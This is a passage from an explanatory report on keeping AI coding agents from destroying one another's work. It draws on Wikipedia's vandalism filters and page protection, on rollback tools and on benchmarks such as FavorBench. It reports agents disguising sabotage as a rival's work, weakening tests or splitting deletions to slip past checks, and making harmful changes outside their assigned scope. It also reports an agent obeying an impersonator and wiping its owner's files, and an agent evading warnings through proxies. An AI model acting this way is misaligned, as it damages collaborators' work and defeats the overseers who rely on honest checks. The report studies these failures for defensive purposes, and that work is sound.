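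Compensation can itself go wrong. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on length in another test, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is safe for a search but badly wrong for an email.

### Holding actions back until they are safe

The most reliable way to keep an email reversible is to delay sending it. Several systems from 2026 borrow the database idea of a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect together or not at all.

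Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort an agent's actions by how far anybody can reverse them.

| Kind of action | Example | What Atomix does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Booking a hotel | Lets it happen at once, and compensates if the transaction fails |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Holds the change back, then applies or discards it |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Tells the agent that the email is in a queue, and sends it only when the transaction succeeds |

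Atomix also waits until no earlier work on the same resources is pending before it finalizes a transaction. It cancels the transaction if an earlier one has changed something the agent read.

In customer-service tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a deliberately introduced fault, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Agents that resumed from saved checkpoints finished 16, and those using six other recovery methods finished zero to two each. However, restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This result depends on someone having correctly labeled email as irreversible.

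*Cordon* also holds back local changes, including deletions. In one test, a cleanup command would have deleted many files inside a folder the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox would have permitted this, but Cordon checked the full list of pending deletions and discarded them because there were too many. Across 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful action before it became permanent, while existing kinds of defense stopped 14. Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows around the risks Cordon addresses, so it may not stop every harmful action in other workflows. Having a person approve the risky steps made the average task 23% slower.

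*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback, the ability to undo an agent's actions, "the rarest capability". It points out that common benchmarks check whether an agent's action was correct but never whether anyone could undo a wrong one, which gives developers little reason to improve rollback.

### Undo can also remove good work

Easy undo also helps an agent that wants to remove a colleague's work. Viégas and colleagues noted in 2004 that wikis make it as easy to remove other people's contributions as to add one's own. Some Wikipedia vandals used the repair tool to restore a long-outdated version and labeled the edit as a repair of vandalism. The migration agents that disguised harmful code as a rival's work could easily have come up with the same deception.

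The risk that an agent will use a revert button to remove a peer's work isn't a very strong objection to having one on a wiki. The agent could delete the text without the button, and a reverted paragraph stays in the history, where the peer or a person can restore it with a click. The agents would likely end up reverting each other repeatedly, which wikis limit with separate rules.

The concern that undo tools can themselves do lasting damage is stronger for Git, and much stronger for compensation, where a second action offsets the first. An agent with enough access can reset a shared branch, force-push the result and clear its own reflog, so that the lost commits survive only if another copy of the repository has them. An agent that can cancel its own flight bookings may also be able to cancel a colleague's, and the colleague can't get the seat back once the airline has sold it to someone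 else.

One remedy is to let agents undo only their own work. Mraz and colleagues propose attaching an identifier to everything a task changes, in every system it touches. Aborting the task would then reverse only its own changes and any work by tasks that had read them. This would stop the payments agent from directly undoing the search agent's commits. But if the payments agent undid commit A, the system would also remove B and C, because both relied on `timeout_ms`. An agent could therefore destroy other agents' work by undoing its own. To prevent this, the system could repair the dependent commits first, or ask whoever is responsible for them before removing anything.

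## Detecting destructive edits

A revert only helps if somebody notices the damage, preferably before anyone builds on it. Wikipedia uses software and volunteers to look for bad edits at several stages. They rely heavily on signs of vandalism such as swearing or a brand-new account, and those signs are mostly missing when an AI agent damages a collaborator's work.

### How Wikipedia catches bad edits

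Edit filters check an edit before the wiki saves it. Volunteers write each filter by hand as a set of conditions. When English Wikipedia turned the filters on in March 2009, the earliest ones targeted blanked articles, obscenities and personal attacks, among other things. A filter against blanking could be as short as this:

```
user_editcount < 10 & old_size > 1000 & new_size < 100
```

One wiki edit filter matches when someone with fewer than ten edits cuts a page of more than 1,000 bytes to under 100. The wiki can then log the edit, tag it for review, warn the editor or refuse to save. An editor who gets a warning can still save the edit, according to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on the filters. Volunteers normally set a new filter only to log matches at first, so they can see which edits it would have stopped. Filters are fast and predictable, but this one misses a vandal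 who leaves 150 bytes on the page.

ClueBot NG, a bot that has patrolled English Wikipedia since 2010, learned from examples of good and bad edits and checks new edits just after they go live. The Verge's *This machine kills trolls* explains that the bot estimates how often an edit's words occur in constructive edits and in vandalism. It then feeds these estimates and other measurements, about 300 in all, into a neural network that outputs the probability of vandalism. Before reverting, the bot checks that nobody has already reverted the page and that the editor isn't on a list of trusted users.

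Other language editions can use a revert-risk model, which estimates the probability that someone will revert an edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained on about 8.6 million edits in 47 languages. Language models score the text that an edit inserts, removes or changes, and a final classifier combines those scores with facts about the edit and the editor. A high score doesn't necessarily mean vandalism, since people also revert honest mistakes and edits they merely dislike.

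Automoderator, a tool from the Wikimedia Foundation, reverts any edit whose revert-risk score exceeds a threshold that each community sets. For the multilingual model, the threshold must be between 0.85 and 1. Guidance on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, recommends starting at around 0.99 and lowering it while watching for mistakes. The tool's designers planned to exempt edits by administrators and bots, new pages, and editors' reverts of their own edits.

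Human patrollers check the edits that the software leaves in place. They watch a list of recent changes, which they can filter to show edits by new accounts or edits that a model rates as probably damaging. Wikipedia's page on cleaning up vandalism also describes Huggle, a program that sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism and lets approved users revert them with one click.

ClueBot NG's outages showed how these layers depend on each other. The bot went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared those periods with normal operation and found that the time to revert a bad edit almost doubled. People and other tools eventually reverted the edits the bot would have caught, so the bot mainly made repair faster. That speed would matter even more among agents that start using each other's code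 within a minute.

### What a threshold does to 1,000 edits

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more bad edits but also flags more good ones. Socio-technologist's *Notes on writing a Wikipedia Vandalism detection paper* (2016) therefore recommends two thresholds. A bot that reverts edits automatically should revert perhaps 1% or 0.1% of good edits. A list for patrollers should contain perhaps 95% of the vandalism, and it can include more good edits because a person will check each edit before reverting it.

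The table below illustrates this trade-off with results the foundation published in Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*. They cover about 3.4 million edits to German Wikipedia between August 2024 and September 2025, with the threshold set to flag 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. The middle column scales the results to 1,000 edits and counts an edit as bad if somebody later reverted it. The last column shows a hypothetical stricter threshold that catches a quarter of the bad edits and flags one good edit in a thousand.

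| Out of 1,000 edits | Patrol list on German Wikipedia | Stricter threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad edits flagged | 32 | 10 |
| Bad edits missed | 8 | 30 |
| Good edits flagged | 144 | 1 |
| Good edits left alone | 816 | 959 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 91% |

A patroller working through the German list would open five or six edits for each one that should be reverted. That is tolerable for a list that a person checks, but it would be disastrous for a bot that reverts automatically, because the bot would remove 144 good edits in every thousand.

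The share of flags that are right also depends on how common bad edits are. If *b* is the fraction of edits that are bad, *r* the fraction of bad edits the system flags and *f* the fraction of good edits it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On German Wikipedia, *b* is 0.04. If it were 0.004 and the detector's *r* and *f* stayed the same, the patrol list's share would fall from 18% to 2%, and the strict threshold's share would fall from 91% to 50%.

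Seriously harmful actions by coding agents may be rarer still. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, its monitor raised a serious flag on GPT-5.6 Sol in about one of every 740 tasks. If that were the true rate of harm, the strict threshold would raise about three false alarms for every real one, so a company that automatically blocked all flagged changes would mostly block harmless ones.

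### Error rates on real wikis

"Error rate" can mean the share of good edits that get flagged or the share of flags that are on good edits. On German Wikipedia, the first was 15% and the second was 82%. Wikimedia's figures for bots are of the second kind, since they give the share of a bot's reverts that somebody undid.

The share of ClueBot NG's reverts that were undone fell from about 16% in its early days to about 8% in June 2023, according to *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023). The bot's maintainer said that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained the model or changed its thresholds. The bot also made fewer reverts, down from 1,500 to 2,500 a day before 2013 to 150 to 200 a day from September 2022 to June 2023. So the edits reaching the bot, or the people checking it, had probably changed. Some of the undone reverts weren't errors, since vandals can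 undo the bot's reverts too.

A later comparison, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, leaves out reverts that the original editor undid. It gives an error rate of 1.7% on Romanian Wikipedia and 6.2% for the volunteer-run bot on Simple English Wikipedia. The 6.2% figure covers one week in January 2026, when the bot made only about 32 reverts, so it seems to reflect two mistakes.

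The same analysis suggests that a threshold chosen using one wiki's data can be inaccurate on another. Using data from Indonesian Wikipedia, the foundation had estimated that Automoderator would be wrong about 1% of the time at a threshold of 0.87. On Simple English Wikipedia, that threshold would have reverted about 580 of the week's 4,508 edits. People and bots there reverted only 509, so at least about 12% of Automoderator's reverts would have removed edits that nobody else reverted. A member of the Automoderator team concluded that the threshold probably wasn't accurate for that wiki.

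A single model does not work equally well on every wiki. With thresholds set to flag 15% of good edits on each wiki, the revert-risk model caught 97% of the bad edits on Lithuanian Wikipedia but only 30% on Malay Wikipedia. Models also lose precision over time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide a recommendation on the optimal retraining frequency for ML models* (2025) estimates the loss at about 1% a year and recommends retraining at least annually. A company that trains a detector on one repository should expect to reset the threshold for the next one, and probably also when it switches to a new agent model.

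### What a wrong revert costs

A wrong revert on a wiki can drive away an editor as well as remove a good edit. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) analyzed 400,000 Wikipedia revisions to compare how much reverts discourage editors with how much they help editors improve. Reverts strongly discouraged editors, but Wikipedia still gained more good work from reverts than it lost by driving people away. The damage was worst when a much more experienced editor reverted a newcomer.

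This is one reason Trokhymovych and colleagues measured bias. In their data, people reverted anonymous edits about 7.9 times as often as edits from registered users. ORES, the older scoring system, flagged anonymous edits 20 times as often, and the new model flagged them 9.5 times as often.

Agents don't quit when their edits are reverted, so a company can tolerate more false alarms than Wikipedia can. But a false alarm may still lead an agent to spend an hour rewriting a change that was already correct, or to reword it until the detector lets it through. Reverting a change that is already in use can also break whatever depends on it. It therefore makes sense to hold suspicious changes before the merge, as edit filters do, because a mistaken flag at that stage only wastes time.

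### Harmful edits that look like good work

Wikipedia already has trouble with plausible text that its cited sources don't support. Wiki Education, an organization that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles through an AI detector, which flagged 178. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that about half of the organization's staff then spent a month in 2025 checking the flagged articles. More than two-thirds failed verification because they contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that didn't include the information.

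No filter for obscenities or blanking would have caught these sentences, and a patroller in a hurry would probably have let them through, so somebody had to open the source. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* explains that the organization uses the detector, Pangram, only because flagged text is more likely to fail verification, and not to catch people cheating. The flag helps reviewers choose which text to check, and they decide whether it stays through a slower comparison with the source.

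Code has the same problem. Suppose the shop's cleanup agent commits a change called "Simplify retry logic", which deletes eleven lines and adds three. The new code is tidier, but one of the deleted lines prevented the shop from charging a customer twice. The change looks like good maintenance because that is what the agent was trying to do. An agent that wants to hide its sabotage, as some did in Anthropic's migration experiment, can make a change that looks just as tidy.

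An edit can also do harm without making the page look worse. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes an investigation into edits that OpenAI's agents attempted on Wikimedia's sites. Some were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other services. Detecting such an edit would require information about what the tool does with the citation, because the edit's wording could be harmless.

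### When every agent uses the same account

The most influential of the revert-risk model's 137 inputs is whether the editor is anonymous. A crude rule that flags every anonymous edit does fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC, the score Trokhymovych and colleagues use, is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen bad edit above a randomly chosen good one.

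Their results also show how much is lost when a detector knows nothing about the editor.

| System | AUC | Share of flags that are right when it catches 75% of bad edits |
|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.84 | 22% |
| New model without information about the editor | 0.84 | 20% |
| New model with it | 0.88 | 28% |

Without that information, a patroller would have to open five edits to find each bad one, instead of between three and four. The new model still works, but a detector would lose its most useful single clue if agents shared their developer's account.

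Giving agents separate accounts would only partly restore the value of account history for detecting destructive edits. On a wiki, a new account is suspicious because vandals often create accounts just to vandalize, while most long-standing editors have shown good faith many times. A coding agent may get a new session for every task, so nearly all sessions are new. The session number doesn't indicate competence, and an agent that has made 500 good commits can still make the next one from a stale copy. Whether a change stays within the scope of the agent's assigned task is probably a better clue than the agent's age.

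Agents can also conceal who they are. In March 2026, Wikipedia editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind that seemed to be an AI agent. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account ignored warnings and edited a range of articles through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. A company can identify its own agents more easily, because it starts them and can make the harness attach an identity that the agent can't change.

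### Tests and dependencies

Unlike an encyclopedia, a codebase can be run after an edit to see whether it works. A test that simulates a slow response from the bank and then counts the charges would catch the cleanup agent's mistake, however tidy the new code looked. The test requires no information about which agent made the change.

Tests can't detect a destructive edit if they don't cover the behavior it breaks. When the team reverted the payments agent's commit in the earlier example, `alerts.js` silently stopped warning staff about slow requests. If no test covers those warnings, every test still passes. An agent can also delete a failing test or weaken it until it passes. One defense is to run the tests from `main` as well as those on the agent's branch, and to ask a person to approve any change that removes a test.

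Where tests are missing, a tool can at least list what depends on the changed code. Searching the repository for `timeout_ms` before the revert would have found `search.js` and `alerts.js`, and the team could have checked both. The list can be long, since hundreds of files may use one common function. A code search also misses dependencies outside the code, such as a spreadsheet in the finance department that imports the shop's daily figures.

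Documents and settings often have no tests. A rule can check that a timeout is a positive number, but not whether 60 seconds suits the banks. For a written policy, the closest thing to a test is reading the source, the slow method Wiki Education uses.

### What the history can reveal

Git already records who last changed each committed line. Two commands are enough to find out whose work the latest commit removed:

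```
git diff HEAD~1 HEAD -- checkout.js    # which lines did it remove?
git blame HEAD~1 -- checkout.js        # who had written them, and when?
```

If several agents commit under one name, the harness can add a line such as `Agent: search-2` to every commit message, and a script can use it to identify the agent. But an agent that only reindents a file becomes the last author of every line it touched, although Git has options to ignore spacing and to follow moved lines. Uncommitted lines have no recorded author, so the history would have had no record of rulestack's 25 drafts.

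From this a workspace could calculate how much of its peers' recent work an agent is removing:

removal share = recent lines by others that the change removes / all recent lines by others in the same files

Suppose "recent" means the past 24 hours, and the search agent added 40 lines to `checkout.js` this morning. If the payments agent's commit removes 30 of them, its removal share is 0.75, and if it removes four, the share is 0.1. The harness might hold back any commit with a share above 0.5 until the search agent or a person has seen it. Recent lines need extra care because somebody is probably still working on them, while a line untouched for three years is more likely to be dead code.

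An edit with a high removal share can be harmless, because the 30 lines may have been wrong, and a reviewer whose job is to remove faulty code will routinely score high. A harmful edit can also have a low share, for example if it deletes only the line that prevents double charges. The measure is best at catching stale copies and resets that wipe out a morning's committed work at once.

Repeated deletion of the same line is a stronger sign of conflict than a single deletion. The harness could store a fingerprint of every line an agent removes, with the agent's name and the time, and check later deletions against these records. If `"timeout_seconds": 60` disappears at 10:05, returns at 10:20 and disappears again at 10:25, two agents probably disagree about it. The check should skip lines that recur by chance, such as a lone bracket. It doesn't have to determine which agent is right, and it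 works even if neither agent knows that the other exists.

### Automated reviewers and a simple alarm

A company can also have another language model review each change. This reviewer could detect that the simplified retry code no longer prevents double charges, which a removal score can't. But like any other detector, it has to find real harm that is rare, and Anthropic's trouble with its false-alarm filter shows how difficult that is. A reviewer that sees only the finished change also has less information than OpenAI's monitor, which could read the agent's plans.

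Agents can also learn what a reviewer lets through. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes a vandalism detector for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and warns that bad actors could use its published code to design edits that escape it. A coding agent often has the checking script in the same repository and can run it as many times as it likes. If a rule blocks commits that delete more than 100 lines, an agent that means no harm and just wants to finish its task may split a 300-line deletion into four commits. Adding up each agent's deletions over a whole day would catch this kind of splitting.

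Simple alarms can still be useful. *They share a disk* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes one built by a developer who runs up to a dozen agent sessions on one machine, each on a different project. He once lost an hour to changes he couldn't explain. His alarm recorded which repositories had no uncommitted changes. When one of them gained some, it reported the repository and branch just once, because he suspected that he would mute anything noisier.

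In about a week the alarm went off for five repositories, and each time a session was doing its assigned work in the right place. The only unexplained deletions were his own, made while tidying folders by hand. All five alarms were false, which would be a failure by Wikipedia's standards, but checking five alarms a week takes only minutes. The alarm would also have missed damage in a folder that two agents were already editing, because that repository would have had uncommitted changes from the start.

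## Protection levels and edit permissions

Wikis and code repositories can restrict who may change a page or file, whereas detection tools act only after an edit. Wikipedia bases these permissions mostly on experience, while repositories base them on the part of the project an editor maintains. An AI agent can satisfy either kind of rule and still break a colleague's work, because it can have permission to change a file without knowing who else relies on it.

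### Who may edit a protected page

Under Wikipedia's protection policy, administrators can give a page one of several protection levels. These are the main ones on English Wikipedia:

| Level | Who can edit | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | Nearly all pages |
| Pending changes | Anyone, but edits by new and unregistered editors wait for approval | Rarely edited pages that attract vandals |
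| Semi-protection | Accounts with at least 10 edits, four days after the first | Persistent vandalism by newcomers |
| Extended confirmed | Accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits | Contentious topics, or pages where semi-protection has failed |
| Template protection | Approved template editors and administrators | Templates that very many pages use |
| Full protection | Administrators | Edit wars, and the Main Page |

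People who can't edit a page may still propose a change on its discussion page, and someone with the necessary rights can make it for them. Administrators normally wait for disruption before they protect a page, then choose the lowest level and the shortest time that will stop it. However, they may protect a heavily used template even if nobody is fighting over it. A template is a block of text or code that other pages display, so one bad edit can damage thousands of pages.

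Few Wikipedia pages are protected, but many readers see them. Hill and Shaw (2015), in *Page Protection*, found that only 0.36% of English Wikipedia's pages had any protection between September 2008 and January 2015. Half of the completed protection periods lasted 14 days or less. But in a typical hour of one week in December 2013, protected articles received 14% of all article views, and about a third of the 1,000 most viewed articles had protection. Popular articles also attract newcomers who help improve them, and protection can keep those newcomers out. Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Protection from Evil and Good*, also point out that protection conflicts with Wikipedia's openness and may hinder improvement.

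Wikipedia's experience thresholds would be of little use for AI agents, because an agent's age and number of past edits are poor predictors of its next edit. The rule for templates is much more useful. The shop's `settings.json` should have stricter limits than a page of help text, because so much other code reads it. A company also has no reason to wait for an accident before setting these limits, because it isn't trying to attract contributions from strangers.

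### Edits that wait for approval

With pending changes, a newcomer can edit a page, but readers who aren't logged in see the last approved version until a reviewer accepts the edit. Anyone who opens the page to edit it gets the newest version, including the unapproved text. If an established editor then adds a paragraph, it also stays hidden from logged-out readers until a reviewer has dealt with the earlier edit.

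Some other language editions go further and use software called FlaggedRevs to hold newcomers' edits to most articles for review. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) examines 17 of these editions in the year before and the year after each one introduced the software. The number of edits by unregistered editors that the public could see before someone reverted them fell at once by about 1.8 standard deviations of its usual monthly variation, which is a very large drop.

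The system hid bad edits but didn't clearly reduce how many people made. The share of edits that others reverted hardly changed, although the researchers had expected contributors to take more care. Newcomers became only very slightly less likely to return, and some evidence suggested that unregistered editors contributed less. The study could have missed effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

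German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and half of all edits by unregistered editors got a decision within two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median delay of more than 13 days. A human volunteer can do something else while waiting, but an agent with a blocked task will often keep looking for another way to finish it. An agent team therefore needs enough reviewers, human or automated, before it requires approval.

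Wikipedia's policy recommends against pending changes, a setting that holds edits for approval, on pages with many edits and for errors that reviewers find hard to recognize, such as plausible misinformation. Agents make many edits, and their mistakes often look like good work, so approval is a weak safeguard unless the reviewer can test the change.

### Protected branches and code owners

Code repositories have similar protections. On GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting Git repositories, an administrator can protect a branch such as `main`. GitHub then blocks force-pushes to that branch by default, and the administrator can also require every change to arrive through a pull request, pass the tests and receive one or more approvals. A required review works much like pending changes, but improves on them because an agent that starts a new branch from `main` gets only approved code,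 whereas a wiki editor starts from the newest text, even if it is unapproved.

A file called `CODEOWNERS` determines who should approve changes to which parts of the project. The shop's might look like this:

```
/payments/       @shop/payments
/search/         @shop/search
/settings.json   @shop/payments
/.github/        @shop/maintainers
```

If a repository's `CODEOWNERS` file assigns `settings.json` to the payments team, GitHub asks that team to review any pull request that changes it. GitHub blocks the merge until the team approves only if the branch's rules require approval from code owners. Assigning an owner to the `.github` folder matters because `CODEOWNERS` is often stored there, and an agent that could freely edit the file could change who owns what.

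These rules depend on each contributor having a separate account. If the payments and search agents both use their developer's account, GitHub can't distinguish one agent's changes from the other's. If that developer is an administrator, some of the rules may not apply to the agents, because GitHub lets administrators bypass branch protection unless someone turns that exception off.

Branch protection also covers only what reaches the server, so it would not have saved rulestack's uncommitted drafts or the PocketOS database. It is still one of the easiest safeguards for a team to adopt, and it stops one agent's force-push from erasing another's commits on `main`.

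### How an owner can harm others with its own file

Code ownership works best if owners know who depends on their files. A programmer who has maintained a shop's settings file for three years probably remembers that the warehouse uses one of the settings, but an agent that was given the file this morning may not know that.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, give a formal model that separates what an agent may change from what its task requires and from what others need. The model has these parts:

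- Every resource *x*, such as a file or a setting, has an owner, own(*x*).
- Every agent *j* has a scope *T*<sub>j</sub>, the set of resources that its current task requires it to change.
- Every party *k* has a score *R*<sub>k</sub>, which depends on some of the resources. Absent teams also have a score, though they make no changes and read no messages.
- A reviewer can change any resource on request. Agents must go through the reviewer to change anything they don't own.

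Let *W* be the set of resources that a change by agent *j* affects. Three separate questions then apply:

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Does the agent have permission? | own(*x*) = *j* for every *x* in *W* |
| Is the change within its scope? | *W* ⊆ *T*<sub>j</sub> |
| Does it harm party *k*? | *R*<sub>k</sub> is lower after the change than before |

In the shop, the payments agent owns all of `settings.json`, but its task is only to lengthen the timeout. The search agent needs to change `results_per_page` from 20 to 10 but can't edit the file. The warehouse team, which has nobody in the conversation, runs a program that uses the same setting to download the day's orders each night, requesting pages that start at 0, 20, 40 and so on.

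| Change by the payments agent | Permission? | Within scope? | Effect on the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| `timeout_seconds` from 30 to 60 | Yes | Yes | None |
| `results_per_page` from 20 to 10 | Yes | No | Its program misses half the orders |
| Add `search_results_per_page`, set to 10 | Yes | No | None |

After the second change, the warehouse still requests orders starting at 0, 20 and 40, but gets only ten each time, so it never receives orders 10 to 19 or 30 to 39. The search agent has what it needs, and nothing in the payments agent's own work fails. The third change would have helped the search agent just as much without harming anyone.

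Choudhury and colleagues call the second and third changes *favors*, meaning unreviewed changes outside the writer's scope that another agent's task needs. They prove that only changes outside an agent's scope can harm others, assuming that the reviewer approves nothing harmful and that owners never cause harm while working within their scope. The proof is short because these assumptions rule out harm from every other kind of change.

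The second assumption often fails. The payments agent's 60-second timeout is within its scope but would harm the search agent if search used it too. Limiting agents to their scope therefore prevents only part of the damage. Scope must also be defined finely enough. If the shop defines it by whole files, the payments agent's scope includes all of `settings.json`, so it also includes the change that breaks the warehouse.

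### How often favors did harm

Choudhury and colleagues built FavorBench, a benchmark of ten small, artificial Python repositories. Each repository has two services that belong to active agents and three that belong to absent teams. In every task, one agent needs a change to something the other owns. The agents have separate goals and get no reward for helping each other. Attempts to write to a file owned by someone else fail, but an agent can change its own files for any reason.

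Each run had 12 tasks. A reviewer was available only for the first two, which were a warm-up. On five of the other ten, called trap tasks, the obvious change broke an absent team's service, though the researchers had checked that a harmless alternative existed. The visible tests still passed after a harmful change, so the agents got no warning from them.

Over 400 runs with four models, owners did favors on 46.9% of tasks. On trap tasks, 43.7% of their favors harmed an absent team. The traps make harm easy by design, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often agents break things in ordinary projects. It does show that many agents with valid permissions fail to check who else uses a setting.

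The two warm-up tasks made a difference. They were harmless in one condition, and in the other they were traps that let the agents see the reviewer reject harmful changes. Each condition had 50 runs per model.

| Model | Tasks with a favor, harmless warm-up | Tasks with a favor, trap warm-up | Harmful favors on trap tasks, harmless warm-up | Harmful favors on trap tasks, trap warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
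| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 42% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 34% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 29% | 0% | 1% |

In FavorBench, seeing rejections substantially reduced harm by the three models that often caused it. On Wikipedia, by contrast, review didn't noticeably improve people's edits. One possible reason is that FlaggedRevs doesn't notify contributors when a reviewer rejects their work, while FavorBench kept the reviewer's decisions in the agents' history. A review system for agents should therefore give the agent the reason for a rejection and pass it on to later sessions that work on the same files.

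Claude did almost no harm because it often found the safer alternative, such as adding a setting for one service instead of changing the value for all of them. The danger in helping outside one's scope therefore comes from changing something shared without checking what else uses it.

### Restricting the helper works better than restricting the request

Choudhury and colleagues then tested written rules on GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs for each rule. The results also show what narrow permissions cost.

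| Rule in the agents' instructions | Tasks with a favor | Requesting agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 86% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 61% |
| Make only changes that your own task needs | 0% | 0% |
| Both rules | 0% | 0% |

Under the rule about where to send requests, agents stopped asking owners directly. But owners still saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them, and the share of harmful favors stayed at about 44%. The rule about what an agent may change stopped favors altogether. A permission system should therefore place its main limit on the agent that makes the change, because that limit applies however the request arrives.

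The very poor results in the last column exaggerate the harm from narrow permissions. FavorBench contains only tasks that the requesting agent can't properly complete without the owner's file, and the reviewer who could have made the change was unavailable. In a separate set of ten runs with the reviewer available throughout, the requesting agents succeeded on 93% of tasks and there were no favors. Agents can work under narrow permissions if they have a reliable way to get exceptions handled.

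The rule blocked many harmless favors. Half of the tasks without a reviewer had no trap, and even on trap tasks more than half of the favors did no damage. If favors were spread evenly over both kinds of task, about 78% of those the rule prevented would have been harmless. A team whose reviewer is asleep could therefore lose a night of work to avoid the minority of changes that would do damage.

### Feedback and safety checks

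A less restrictive approach is to let agents help each other but tell them when their help breaks something. In another set of runs, with only trap tasks, GPT-6 Luna received the results of the absent teams' tests after each task. One version listed the failures and the files that caused them, and the other also identified the exact setting or line. A third approach deducted points from the agents for every test they broke.

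| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Share of favors that did harm | Harmful favors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Points deducted for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
| Failures and files listed | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Exact cause identified | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

The last column is the product of the two middle ones. By that measure, exact feedback and the penalty reduced harm about equally, but agents with feedback helped each other much more often. The penalty also led to some safer favors. In one task, an owner working without the penalty raised a limit for every service. With the penalty, the agents created a separate limit for the one service that needed it.

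Even with feedback, agents did 18 harmful favors per 100 tasks, and feedback arrives only after the damage. FavorBench restored the repository before every task, so early mistakes didn't affect later tasks. In the shop, however, the warehouse would already have missed a night's orders by the time feedback arrived. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that an agent did no harm. In one FavorBench task, an agent kept a service's test passing by raising a queue's declared capacity from 1,200 to 1,680, without evidence that real servers could handle the extra load.

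If the same tests ran before the merge, the repository could use them to approve or refuse changes outside an agent's scope. Choudhury and colleagues describe a rule under which an agent may always work within its scope, but may go beyond it only if a check shows that the change harms nobody else. They prove that the rule is safe if the check never wrongly approves a harmful change and the model's two assumptions hold. They didn't test the rule, and no real check is that reliable. Still, the warehouse team could write a test that every order arrives exactly once. The payments agent could then add a new setting for search without waiting for a person's approval, but the repository would refuse its change to the shared setting.

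### Written rules and enforced limits

The rule that ended favors in FavorBench was only a sentence in the agents' instructions. It held in all 200 tasks without a reviewer, but a test this small could easily miss a failure rate of 1%. Other results suggest that whether agents obey such a rule depends heavily on what else they read. When GPT-6 Luna had only four turns per task, it did no favors, but adding an instruction to help raised its rate of favors to 87%. An agent that follows one instruction so readily may also follow a later one that contradicts it.

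Agents can also misjudge who is entitled to give them instructions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and broad control over their own virtual machines, then invited 20 researchers to try to break them (*Agents of Chaos*, February 2026). In one case, a researcher who didn't own an agent called Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its owner's local email setup instead. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

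Ash could sometimes tell its owner from other people. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where Ash already knew the researcher, Ash checked the account number and refused to obey. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted the false identity and deleted the files that held its memory and settings. In another case, Ash agreed to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that a researcher could edit. The researcher later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server.

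These agents could rewrite their own operating instructions. A rule in a file that an agent can edit holds only as long as the agent chooses to leave it alone. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a researcher's repeated requests to alter email records directly on a disk it could reach, even though nothing prevented it from doing so. But it had already given the same researcher emails containing its owner's bank details, so its good judgment in one situation did not guarantee good judgment in another.

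The study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers were deliberately adversarial, and their setup didn't follow the agent software's own security recommendations. Most agents in a company's codebase face confused colleagues more often than attackers. But a confused colleague can also ask an agent to delete the wrong file, and the agent can't comply if it doesn't have permission to delete that file.

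In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. For AI agents, the job changes with every task, so the permissions should too. The harness could give the payments agent a grant like this one:

```
task: payments-timeout
expires: when the task closes
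may change:
  payments/checkout.js
  settings.json: timeout_seconds
```

The operating system can enforce the list of files an agent may edit by making everything else read-only for that agent. It can't distinguish between settings in the same file, so a check on the server would have to compare the old and new versions of `settings.json` before the merge. The agent must not be able to change either control. If a team gives agents full administrator rights, which some agents had in Anthropic's migration experiment, its limits are in effect only written instructions.

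A grant limits what an agent may change, but agents with overlapping grants can still change the same setting at the same time, so some teams also use temporary reservations. The bigger problem is predicting what a task will need to change. Renaming one function may require changes in 40 files, and an agent often discovers this halfway through. If every extra file needs a person's approval, people will start approving without looking. A reasonable compromise is to automatically grant low-risk additions, such as test files or code that only the agent's own service uses, and to send anything with outside users to a reviewer.

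### Who controls the permissions

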